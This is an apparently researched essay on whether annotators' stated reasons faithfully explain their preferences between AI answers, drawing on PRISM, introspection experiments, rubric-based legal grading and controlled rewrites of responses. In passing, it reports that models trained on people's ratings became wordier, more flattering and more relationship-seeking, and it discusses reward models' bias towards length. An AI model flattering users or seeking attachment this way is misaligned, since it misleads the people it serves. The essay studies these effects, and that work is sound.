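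*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also found that the choice of measure matters. It compared the importance people gave to features of moral decisions with the importance estimated from their choices. The two matched more consistently across groups of participants when measured by the rank order of the features than by their importance scores.

People may also weigh the same feature differently from one request to the next. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in conversations without a set theme, and the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller. This may be because controversial questions need fuller answers and some people accept that a model shouldn't take sides. A single slider for "how important is this to you?" can't capture such differences, so someone could answer it honestly and still appear inconsistent.

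Mismatched measures, averaging and context probably all contribute, but we can't tell from PRISM how much each matters. Chen and colleagues propose asking people about both abstract attributes and concrete features, then varying both in the answers those people rate. If both were measured equally well and people's reports about length were still much less accurate than their reports about factuality, that would be real evidence that people have poor insight into the cues they respond to.

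### Predicting a person's next choice

Knowing someone's priorities could still be useful if it helped predict which answers they would prefer. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model, which learns from many participants and assumes the same weights for everyone. The model picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time in conversations it hadn't seen. They then added different kinds of information about the participant.

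| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, matched with perceived profiles | 0.02 |
| Ratings of reasons from other conversations | −0.17 |
| Comments on length and format from other conversations | 0.13 |
| Which models the person had rated highly before | 0.13 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
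| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | 1.11 |

Adding the best personal information corrected about one prediction in 770, while using a better model of people in general corrected about one in 90. The 0.13-point gain from comments on length and format is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues tried 12 kinds of comparison without adjusting for the number of attempts.

The PRISM ratings didn't improve predictions, whereas the spoken reasons in PersonaJudge had helped slightly. This may be because PersonaJudge annotators could describe anything they had noticed, while PRISM participants moved sliders for seven fixed attributes. The studies also used different tasks and prediction methods.

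Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially over length, so these small gains don't mean that people all want the same thing. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average length weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer shorter answers.

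Differences between people's weights are hard to identify from six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations with real differences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low, so a low correlation is expected with so little data. By contrast, people's ratings of their reasons had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. But consistent reasons aren't necessarily accurate, since someone could credit helpfulness every time out of habit.

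A later experiment with some of the same people also found little benefit from personal data. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was trained to adapt to that person's earlier ratings, and another was trained on everyone's ratings together. People preferred both to a standard model, but the personalized model was only marginally better than the pooled one. People's preferences may have changed in two years, or the original ratings may have contained too little information about each person.

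Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, although the original survey had no question about whether they wanted them.

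## Jam and posters: when giving reasons changes the preference

PRISM's survey asked people about their general priorities. Having to explain a particular preference just before expressing it can change that preference. The best-known evidence comes from two small experiments in the early 1990s, one with strawberry jam and one with posters. If annotators react the same way, a written reason may accurately explain a choice that the annotator would not have made without being asked for a reason.

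### Five jams

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each one. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their major. Wilson and Schooler then compared the students' ratings with an expert ranking. According to the video journal JoVE, the experts were seven trained panelists who had ranked 45 jams.

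Newell and Shanks, who also questioned the stockings experiment, give the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had. To illustrate the difference, suppose the experts rank five jams A, B, C, D, E. A student who ranks them B, A, D, E, C has a correlation of 0.6 with the experts, while one who ranks them C, B, E, A, D, putting the experts' favourite fourth, has a correlation of 0.1.

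In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take the following semester, and their choices were compared with how students had evaluated those courses. One group analysed their reasons, another evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of reflection led to choices that agreed less with the evaluations than the control group's choices did. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions* (2009) reports that the control group was also more likely to remember the important information about the courses.

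In Wilson and Schooler's explanation, analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. HelpSteer2's annotators did something close to the second when they rated both responses on five qualities before choosing, so the rating form may have made some pairs seem closer than they would have at first reading.

### Posters to take home

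People who disagree with experts about jam haven't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accept this and say nobody has grounds to criticize a choice if the person who made it is happy with it. Their experiment therefore measured how happy people later were with their choices.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters from 1 to 9. The experimenter then unexpectedly let each woman take one home.

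About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of them by phone. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. The satisfaction scores in the table combine these answers, with zero as the average.

| | Wrote about something else | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters | 7.1 | 6.0 |
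| Average rating of the humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | 0.26 | −0.26 |

At the time, the women who had written reasons liked the poster they chose at least as much as the others liked theirs, so their disappointment seems to have developed later. They also had little need to choose a poster that matched their reasons. The experimenter had told them they wouldn't have to hand in their answers, put the sheets in a waste bin, and left the room while they chose. (The researchers did analyse the sheets afterwards.)

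Among the women who took an art poster, those who had written reasons were less satisfied than those in the control group. This fits less well with the explanation that writing reasons causes regret by leading people to the wrong poster, since the two groups should then have been equally satisfied. The women who took a humorous poster after writing reasons were still the least satisfied of all. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the women chose their own posters and some of the groups were tiny.

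### From reasons to a new preference

Wilson and colleagues illustrate their explanation with someone looking at a Monet. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. She likes the painting at once but can't say exactly why.
2. When she has to give reasons, she names what is easy to put into words. Some of the colours aren't very pleasing, and a haystack is a boring subject.
3. She infers from these reasons that she doesn't like the painting much.
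4. If she has to choose now, she goes by this new opinion and takes something else.
5. Over the next few weeks the reasons fade from her mind, her usual way of judging pictures returns, and she regrets the choice.

The written reasons support the second step. The women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. The control group overwhelmingly preferred the art posters, so these reasons probably don't reflect what made people like or dislike the posters at first. But Wilson and colleagues didn't measure what the women thought before they wrote, so we can only infer their first preference from the control group.

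For the third and fourth steps, an assistant scored how much liking each woman's reasons implied. On average, these scores correlated 0.93 with the women's ratings and 0.58 with their choices. The same pattern would appear if the women had already formed an opinion and written reasons to suit it. But the women were randomly assigned to write reasons or not, so the difference between the groups shows that writing reasons changed some preferences, though not that any particular reason did. Nobody observed the fifth step directly.

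Here the reason comes before the choice, whereas in a post hoc rationalization it comes after. If a woman wrote that the cat was funny, came to like the poster more as a result and took it home, "I chose it because it was funny" would be a faithful explanation of her choice but a poor guide to what she wanted on her wall.

### Who changes their mind, and about what

Expertise seems to reduce the effect of giving reasons. Among the women who had taken fewer art courses, those who wrote reasons rated the art posters 5.56, compared with 7.39 in the control group, and the humorous posters 6.08, compared with 3.63. Among the women who had taken more art courses, writing reasons made little difference to either rating. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject have mostly consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will support their first reaction. However,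 they had data on art courses for only 35 women, and the difference between the more and less experienced women could be due to chance.

Whether giving reasons changes a preference should also depend on what is being compared. Wilson and colleagues expect no such change with a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. An annotator who knows tax law is in a similar position when comparing the two tax answers, but one comparing two poems or two condolence messages is more like the women choosing posters.

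Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people who focus on how they feel about something, without explaining it, don't change their attitudes in this way. Asking annotators which response they liked more, and how strongly, might therefore disturb their preferences less than asking them why.

Newell and Shanks raise several objections to the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, which could mean they were trying to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more, but five people are too few to settle the question. Neither of these objections works as well against the poster study, where the women chose in private and could see the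 posters while they wrote.

The popular lesson of the jam study, that people decide better when they think less, has held up badly. One much-cited experiment found that 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after careful thought. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people that found no advantage for distraction. Other studies judged choices by each person's own view of what mattered, and most people chose in line with that view however they had been told to think. These experiments didn't ask for written reasons, so they are stronger evidence against the popular lesson than against the jam result. Wilson and Schooler claimed only that an unexamined choice is sometimes better.

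### A large test with political opinions

There seems to be no large direct replication of either study. *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which more than 4,000 participants in Britain each gave an opinion on four political issues, such as the minimum wage or the top rate of income tax. Half first had to list as many reasons for their view as they could. They typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before giving their opinion, while the others spent six.

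Blumenau tested a theory from the political scientist John Zaller, in which people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. If someone's opinion V is the average of J considerations, each drawn from a range with variance σ², then

variance of V = σ² / J

Someone who thinks of four considerations instead of one will therefore give answers with half the standard deviation. Writing down reasons should make opinions steadier over time.

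Writing reasons had no detectable effect on how stable people's opinions were. Participants gave their opinions again a few months later, and the correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.007 higher for those who wrote reasons, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.049. Writing reasons also had no detectable average effect on how far people disagreed with one another, or on whether they leaned left or right. It made people's views on different issues slightly more consistent with each other in one sample, but not in a second.

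Blumenau thinks the results fit the view that people use reasons to justify opinions they reach by instinct. On that view, most stated reasons in politics would be rationalizations. But the results would also make sense if people's reasons caused their opinions and they used the same reasons every time. Averages could also hide changes, because people the exercise moved left would cancel out people it moved right. In the poster study, nearly everyone found the humorous posters easier to praise, so the changes all went the same way.

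Annotation probably includes both kinds of case. Some people have firm views on whether an AI model should take sides on immigration, and asking them for reasons is unlikely to change those views. Few people have firm views on which of two summaries of a recipe is better, so asking for reasons is more likely to change their preference.

### Preferences formed during the task

The idea that people often form preferences when asked for them applies to much more than jam. Paul Slovic set it out in a 1995 paper on the construction of preference. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, people don't already have a complete ranking of their options. This helps explain why people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, and why they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

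Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Some prompts were paraphrases of each other. When one annotator rated both versions, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

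Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these showed no real preference and 14 showed a constructed one. For example, one participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and they think a different reading stood out each time, though the participant didn't explain either rating.

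Such inconsistency can change a dataset's labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent ratings didn't cancel out. Someone who extracted criteria from the majority verdicts would be explaining different judgments depending on which annotators were kept.

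The flipped verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people really think. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent without having thought about any of them, so part of the link between consistency and high ratings may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unresolved whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model. They also point out that checking for inconsistency misses some problems. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look reliable.

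When people form a judgment during the task, a test of faithfulness has to recreate the conditions in which they formed it. For the woman who took the cat poster after writing reasons, that would mean replacing it with a poster that isn't funny and having her write reasons again. If she then took the Monet, her first choice depended on the joke. But a criterion such as "prefer the funny poster" would have failed to predict the choices of 20 of the 21 women who hadn't written reasons, and it might fail to predict hers a month later. Researchers who make claims about why people prefer something should therefore report how they asked them.

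This limits what developers can conclude from a faithful criterion. A model's users mostly read an answer without explaining their reaction, much as the control group looked at the posters. If annotators write their reasons before choosing, the criteria extracted from their choices may describe them well but not the users. In most of the datasets discussed so far, annotators gave the reason after the choice, too late to affect it. But an annotator who expects to write a justification may look for a choice that is easy to justify. After 50 pairs, the reasons given for earlier pairs will also be fresh in the annotator's mind, and people who had explained choosing a face that was actually swapped in for their choice were more likely to choose that face later.

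### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI systems professionally have run into a related problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic graders for a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also learned from grading what their criteria should be, so they kept revising them. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

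Evaluators may add a criterion because they have discovered something they already cared about, or because they want to justify a score. For example, someone evaluating tax answers may see one that cites a rule for the wrong year, realize that this matters, and add "uses current law". Or they may like an answer for its friendly opening and add "has an engaging tone" to justify the high score they want to give it. The list of criteria doesn't show which of these happened. One way to find out is to apply the new criterion to answers the evaluator hasn't seen and check whether their first impressions agree with it.

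Since then, several groups have tried to avoid drift by fixing the criteria in advance, as the experts behind RubricBench did. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested how well 51 practising lawyers judge with such a rubric. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each of 30 legal tasks. On some tasks, a lawyer scored the three answers against a rubric written by other legal experts. On other tasks, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one.

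| | Rubric scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the version meant to be better | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ so much because each one pools all the judgments on a task. With about 51 direct comparisons per task, a modest advantage on each comparison was enough to produce a nearly perfect ranking.

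This looks similar to the jam study's result, but with experts as the judges. Lawyers who judged by explicit criteria were less sensitive to quality than lawyers who just chose. The criteria may have directed the first group's attention to the wrong things, since versions of different quality got the same points on about three-quarters of individual criteria, and those criteria couldn't help anyone choose between them.

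But the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge another 300 pairs after regenerating the weaker answer so that the length difference was reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the direct comparisons' advantage over guessing goes with length. Taking that part away leaves

50 + 0.34 × 16.9 ≈ 55.7%

which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. This isn't an exact comparison, because length may have raised the rubric scores too. It also isn't clear that the lawyers were wrong to favour length. As Yang and colleagues point out, a longer legal answer may be better because it deals with more exceptions.

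The lawyers may have done better with direct comparison because it let them use expertise that they would struggle to put into words and a rubric would leave out, or because it let them use a shortcut that a rubric prevents. All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as graders also did better with direct comparison, so the advantage probably doesn't depend entirely on a lawyer's unspoken expertise. Lawyers using the rubric also scored one answer at a time, so the formats differed in more than the criteria. Having lawyers read the rubric and then compare two answers would show the effect of the criteria more clearly.

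### Stating the criterion first

A criterion that an annotator has in mind before choosing can cause the choice, unlike one extracted afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make this happen. Algorithms that learn from preferences assume that people choose in a certain way, and the researchers wanted people's choices to fit that assumption more closely.

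The study used a simple driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one point and reaching the goal earns 50. People watched two short routes and said which they preferred. Under a rule called partial return, the better route collects more points along the way. Under another, called regret, the better route gives up less of what the driver could still have earned.

Suppose both routes start four moves from the goal and last three moves. Route A picks up a coin but ends seven moves from the goal. Route B heads straight for the goal and stops one move short.

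| | Points so far | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 − 7 + 50 = 41 | 46 − 41 = 5 |
| Route B | −3 | −3 − 1 + 50 = 46 | 46 − 46 = 0 |

Partial return favours A by one point, so under the usual logistic formula a person who judges by partial return would choose A about 73% of the time. Regret favours B by five points, so a person who judges by regret would choose A less than 1% of the time. Both people want to score as highly as possible in the game, yet they give nearly opposite answers.

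Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the relevant totals, trained them to follow one of the rules, or changed the wording of the question. The first two made people's choices conform closely to whichever rule the researchers wanted. Changing the wording also worked, but only for some rules in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, they completely failed to follow one of the rules, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

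Someone who has learned the regret rule and picks B because of it can truthfully give the rule as their reason, since they would have chosen differently if A had wasted fewer moves. The explanation is faithful, but the training produced the preference it explains. This does little harm in the game, because the researchers set the points and know what counts as success. Nobody sets the points for a good condolence message, so annotators who judge one by a rule may only be repeating the developer's opinion.

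The same could happen with extracted criteria. Suppose annotators choose answers by length, but a method extracts "prefer the more accurate answer" from their choices. The developer puts this criterion in the guidelines for the next round. The new annotators check the facts and choose accordingly, and the method extracts the same criterion again. The criterion is now a faithful explanation, although it was a rationalization in the first round. Its accuracy in the second round is not evidence of why the first annotators chose as they did.

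People who are given criteria in advance may not use them, either. Yang and colleagues mention research on halo effects, in which a grader's overall impression influences the score on each criterion. An annotator who has already decided that Response B is better may fill in the rubric to match. Developers could check for this by randomly assigning annotators different criteria for the same pairs. On the tax pair, a group told to put accuracy first should pick the long, correct answer more often than a group told to put brevity first. If both groups choose alike, the instructions aren't driving their choices.

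### When reflection helps

Giving reasons first can improve some judgments. An annotator who has to explain a preference between the tax answers may check who qualifies for the deduction and find that the cheerful answer is wrong. Which answer is correct depends on the law, not on a first impression of tone or layout. Wilson and colleagues accept that a new attitude may be better informed and less impulsive than the one it replaces. They also think people should examine some of their feelings, such as racial prejudice, even if the change is only temporary. This might apply to an annotator who marks down an answer for its dialect.

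The case against asking for reasons is strongest when people are judging by their own experience and much of that experience is hard to describe. Someone who reads two short stories may be moved by one but only be able to say that the other has a clearer structure. If clear structure is easier to write about, asking for reasons will shift choices towards it, and a model trained on those choices will learn to produce it. Headings, lists and extra detail are among the easiest features of a response to name, but nobody seems to have tested whether annotators choose responses with these features more often when they must give reasons.

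Developers could run such a test with little effort by randomly assigning half their annotators to write reasons before choosing and the other half just to choose. They could then extract criteria from each group's choices and see which set better predicts how satisfied users are after a few weeks with the model.

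## Controlled rewrites: changing one feature to see whether the choice moves

When accurate tax answers are nearly always longer, people's choices between them can't show whether they prefer accuracy or length. Researchers can test this by writing new pairs in which both answers are equally accurate but one is longer. Given 100 such pairs, an annotator who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either answer and should pick the longer one about 50 times, while one who follows length 65% of the time should pick it about 65 times. The first annotator would pick the longer answer at least 60 times in only about 3% of such experiments, and the second in about 88%. With 100 ordinary pairs, the chance of ranking the wrong criterion first was about 24%.

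An annotator may care about both, so researchers also need pairs of equal length in which only one answer is correct.

A regression fitted to ordinary choices can sometimes predict the effect of changing one feature. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) studies how language models choose between numbers and between names. The researchers fitted a regression to these choices, then built new pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as similar as possible. The regression's predictions correlated 0.94 with the actual win rates for numbers and 0.88 for names. But a number has only a few features that could matter, and researchers can list most of them, which they can't do for a four-paragraph answer.

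### Experiments on people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, experimented with models that are now long out of date. They gave each model a hidden instruction to answer assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

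Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a special instruction, although the researchers counted fewer in the cautious ones. An annotator could therefore write "B was more accurate" because B sounded more assertive.

But the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Simple answers also sounded less assertive. The models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, up from 3.5%, though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis. They also collected ratings rather than choices between matched answers.

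They also showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of an irrelevant answer seems to have affected their judgment of its accuracy.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between matched answers. GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs for each of five features, so that the answers in a pair differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the result. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those needed expert knowledge. They also tested four reward models on the same pairs and examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the data used to train those models.

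The table shows how often the answer with more of a feature won. The ordinary figures cover only pairs in which exactly one answer had the feature.

| Feature | Ordinary pairs | Rewritten pairs, people | Rewritten pairs, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists and structure | 65.5% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Length | no figure given | 33.7% | 60.1% |

In the ordinary pairs, answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time, so a method that extracts criteria from those pairs might return "prefer technical language". But when answers were rewritten so that jargon was the main difference, people chose the plainer one about four times out of five. Experts may use more jargon and also write better answers, which would explain both results. The preference for structure was stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the ordinary ones.

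Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs. The two sets of pairs also came from different people and prompts, and some of the rewrites used extreme jargon. One replaced "blood pressure" with talk of "hemodynamic homeostasis". People might reject that and still like an ordinary technical term.

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study faced something closer to the tax example. In the original comparisons, the version meant to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time, so "prefer the better analysis" and "prefer the longer answer" fitted the lawyers' choices almost equally well. Comparing pairs by the size of the length difference showed little sign that length mattered. Lawyers picked the version meant to be better 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length differences, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

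When Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length, the excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. It should have stayed at 70.3% if only the intended quality mattered, or fallen to 29.7% if only length mattered. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer but not to how much longer it was. The new, longer answers may also have contained better analysis.

Yang and colleagues tested length because they suspected it mattered, not because a method had extracted it from the lawyers' choices. No study from 2026 appears to have extracted criteria from people's preference pairs and then tested them on people by rewriting responses. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system that finds misleading shortcuts in text classifiers and verifies them by intervention. The paper also applied the system to the human preference benchmark RewardBench 2, where headings and apologetic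 refusals correlated with winning or losing. It did not run the intervention there because there was no target model to test.

### Why clean rewrites are difficult

An example from Bharadwaj and colleagues shows how hard it is to change only length. The short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol. It has more information and more jargon, so someone who rejects it may be rejecting the jargon rather than the length.

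Making an answer longer always adds something, whether facts, examples or padding, so "Does length matter?" is too vague a question for an experiment. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar point about changing a patient's gender in a prompt, where even a one-word swap can alter other features of the text that influence a model. It suggests, among other things, defining the change more narrowly, or making it in several ways and checking that the effect is stable. For the tax answers, one long version could explain exceptions to the rule and another could repeat the main point. If annotators favoured only the version with exceptions, "prefer the longer answer" would be the wrong criterion.

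Researchers can also adjust for unwanted differences statistically, usually by representing each text as a list of numbers and controlling for those numbers. However, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a detailed representation also identifies which version of the text it came from, leaving no variation to study. A less detailed representation misses some of the unwanted differences.

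Even a small, careful edit may not test what it is meant to test. *LIBERTy* (2026) argues that language models imitate human editors well because both make minimal changes, but that matching human edits doesn't show what would have followed if the underlying fact had been different. A writer who misunderstood the home-office rule would probably have written a different answer throughout, rather than the correct answer with one sentence changed.

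### Rewriting a text twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, try to cancel unwanted changes by comparing two rewrites with each other. To test whether a reward model prefers longer answers, the steps are:

1. Have a language model rewrite a long answer as a short one, changing nothing else.
2. Have it rewrite the short version as a long one.
3. Subtract the reward model's score for the short rewrite from its score for the long rewrite, and ignore the original.

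For a text y that has the feature, the difference is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward model's score, and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with the feature. For a text that starts without the feature, the two rewrites happen in the opposite order. The average of δ over many texts estimates the feature's effect.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues tested whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected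 and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

The method also showed a much smaller effect of length in existing reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues think the supposed bias towards length may come mainly from that kind of comparison.

They prove that rewriting twice gives the right average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the feature under study. Correcting typos probably meets the first assumption. Changing length often doesn't, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The long rewrite therefore still has more facts than the short one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote their answers twice, so their length results have this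 limitation.

The second assumption may be less realistic for people than for reward models. A typo might hardly matter in a friendly reply but make an authoritative legal answer look careless.

### Reward models and people

A reward model is much easier to test than a person because researchers can score thousands of versions cheaply, and earlier versions don't affect later scores. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

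*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on written explanations of reward models' preferences. It added the behaviour named in an explanation to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the lower-scoring response's score rose and the higher-scoring response's score fell. GPT-4o's explanations predicted three reward models' preferences with 75% to 79% accuracy, but passed only 36% of the time on average. Explanations from models trained on the results of earlier interventions passed 38% to 48% of the time and predicted preferences with 82% to 92% accuracy.

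Some explanations may have failed because the rewrite was poor or because another feature kept the score high. Even so, the gap is direct evidence that a written explanation can predict a preference well without describing a feature that reliably changes it.

This evidence is about reward models and doesn't show what influenced the people whose choices trained them. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, reward models usually chose the longer answer, while people usually chose the shorter one. A developer who tested the criterion "prefer the longer answer" only on the reward models would have concluded that it was broadly right.

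Testing a language-model judge has the same limitation. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) compares judges that see a criterion with judges that don't. It checks separately whether the criterion matters for a type of request and whether it explains the result for a particular pair. For example, accuracy could matter for tax questions in general but not explain a choice between two correct answers. Because the judges are models, the comparison shows how a criterion affects the models' judgments, not whether annotators used it.

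### What a faithfulness test has to specify

Even with perfect rewrites, researchers have to decide what would count as a faithful explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse a test of faithfulness as a choice of comparisons, a rule for what counts as a favourable response, and a way to combine the results. They write it as

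Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's score in favour of the output that e explains. The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω to make, such as deleting certain words. The rule ℓ measures how favourable the model's response to each comparison is, and A combines these measurements, usually by averaging.

Two common tests show why the choices matter. The sufficiency test keeps only the features an explanation names and measures how far the score falls. A smaller fall is better. The comprehensiveness test removes the named features instead, and a larger fall is better. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model that gives a score of 20 when all four features are present. The table compares two explanations of that score.

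| Features named | Score with only these | Fall (sufficiency) | Score without these | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

"2 and 3" is more faithful by sufficiency because 13 is less than 14, but "3 and 4" is more faithful by comprehensiveness because 19 is more than 15. Both rankings are correct because the tests check different claims. Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to support the output, while comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on them.

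Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. One method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either factor in the notice.

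The paper covers explanations of a model's output for a particular input, so applying it to people is an extension. It is still useful when either accuracy or length alone would have led an annotator to pick Response B. Removing one feature at a time would miss both reasons, because the other would still be enough, but a sufficiency test would detect both. Anyone who calls "prefer the accurate answer" a faithful explanation should therefore specify whether accuracy had to be necessary, sufficient or both.

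### A proposed test on annotators

Researchers could test an extracted criterion on the people whose choices produced it. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI might extract "prefer the more accurate answer" from annotators' choices between tax answers when "prefer the longer answer" fits those choices about as well.

1. Write four answers to each of 100 new tax questions: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, wrong and long. Put all of them through the same number of rewrites. Lengthen half the long answers with relevant detail and the other half with repetition.
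2. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the study check that the versions match in tone and layout.
3. Publish the predictions of both criteria before collecting any choices, along with the result that would count against each one.
4. Have the original annotators judge the pairs over several sessions. Show them some pairs again a few weeks later, with the answers on opposite sides.
5. Randomly assign half the annotators to choose without giving reasons, and the other half to write a reason for each choice.

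If annotators follow a single criterion 65% of the time, the predictions are:

| Pair | Choice to count | If accuracy drives choices | If length drives choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, different lengths | Longer | 50% | 65% |
| Equally long, only one correct | Correct | 65% | 50% |
| Short and correct against long and wrong | Correct | 65% | 35% |

If the first two figures are both clearly above 50%, both features matter, and the third row shows which matters more. Annotators might also use length as a sign of accuracy. To check, researchers could tell some of them which answers are correct. If they then stop preferring longer answers, they were probably using length to judge accuracy.

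The researchers should report each person's results as well as the average, which could hide opposite preferences. They should also let annotators answer "unsure". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering this option without penalty because a forced answer can hide the lack of a preference.

Repeated judgments would show how much of each person's behaviour there is to explain. If an annotator picks their usual answer to a pair with probability p, two independent judgments agree with probability

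p² + (1 − p)²

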